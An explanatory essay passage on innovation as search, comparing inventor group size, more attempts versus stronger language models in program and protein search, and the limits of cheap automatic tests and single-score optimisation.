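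Inventions on the way to those targets came in bursts, with long periods of little progress between them. A burst began when someone built a useful circuit such as AND or OR, and ended when inventors had built most of what it made possible. Larger groups had fewer inventions than a lone inventor would have had after the same total number of attempts, though they later caught up. Suyama and Sato's explanation is that extra inventors are of limited use early on, because some simple circuits must exist before anyone can build more complex ones.

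Improvements accumulated more smoothly, and their number grew roughly as the square root of the number of attempts. At that rate, a group of four reaches any given number of improvements in a quarter of the time one inventor needs, but at any given time it has only twice as many. A faster searcher in the design-structure model has the same two advantages.

Suyama and Sato's conclusion that a larger group is not enough to accelerate innovation seems too strong, because the groups of eight finished much sooner. The results better support a narrower claim, that each added inventor contributes less than the one before. The simulation also includes at most eight inventors, who never discuss their work or divide it up. The researchers identified the pattern of bursts only after seeing the data.

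### More attempts or a stronger model

Programmers can now automate both proposing and testing changes to a program. In language-model-guided program search, which Google DeepMind used in AlphaEvolve (2025), a language model suggests changes, a computer scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further suggestions. The enzyme data allow similar experiments in biology because a computer can look up any variant's measured fitness. *Efficient Searches in Protein Sequence Space Through AI-Driven Iterative Learning* uses these data to test an AI-driven search.

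A developer who wants better results can run more attempts or use a stronger model. If a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem in each independent attempt, it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts. A stronger model with a 1% chance per attempt needs 100 attempts to reach about the same chance. More attempts don't help if the weaker model can't produce the necessary idea.

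The overall curve depends on how the chance of success per attempt varies across problems. If the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of problems still unsolved after n attempts is 1/(n + 1), the same formula as for the expected cost in Muth's model. In a harder set, more problems have chances close to zero, so the unsolved share falls more slowly.

*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports how much Anthropic's successive models could speed up a piece of code for training AI. The best speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, a 17-fold gain. In the design-structure model, an equal gain from more attempts alone would require about 5,200 times as many attempts with the typical learning rate (γd* = 3), but only 17 times as many with γd* = 1.

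Stronger models seem to have had a large effect, but Anthropic measured its own models on a single task. A large speed-up is also easier to achieve if the original code was slow. And unless every model had the same time and number of attempts, some of the gain could have come from more search.

The other case concerns extra attempts with one model. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems at a fixed budget on FrontierMath Erdős, a set of mathematics problems from Epoch AI. Across all attempts, it reportedly solved five. If the extra attempts had raised the number of attempts tenfold, solutions would have grown roughly as the 0.4 power of attempts; if a hundredfold, as the 0.2 power. Neither figure would be reliable with so few problems. The total of five also counts a success in any attempt, so it may include attempts made under different conditions.

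These cases involve different tasks and measures of success, so they cannot show whether a stronger model is generally a better use of resources than more attempts. A fair comparison would give several models the same problems and record each one's best result after 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts. Plotting the best result against the number of attempts would show whether a stronger model only shifts the curve, as a better screening method does, or also makes it steeper.

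### When a test is cheap and automatic

The tests in all these searches were fast, cheap or both. A computer can check a logic circuit in a fraction of a second. The enzyme experiment tested a quarter of a million variants at the same time, in flasks that each began with about 19 cells per variant. If each variant had been a turbine blade that needed 1,000 hours of testing, a single test stand would have taken about 30,000 years to test them all. A thousand stands would still have needed 30 years, not counting the work of making the blades.

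Engineers can replace some physical tests with simulations, but the results of a fast search then depend on how accurate the simulation is. Timing a program on a computer measures its real speed on that computer, but a blade that lasts twice as long in a simulation may crack in an engine. The more designs engineers try, the more likely it is that the best-scoring one scored well because of an error in the simulation.

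A single score can also leave out something important. In Lenski's experiment, natural selection favored bacteria that outgrew their competitors. Fink and Manhart note that the evolved bacteria came to produce less biomass from their food. An engine maker whose automatic test measured only thrust could likewise end up with engines that became more powerful but less fuel-efficient with each version.
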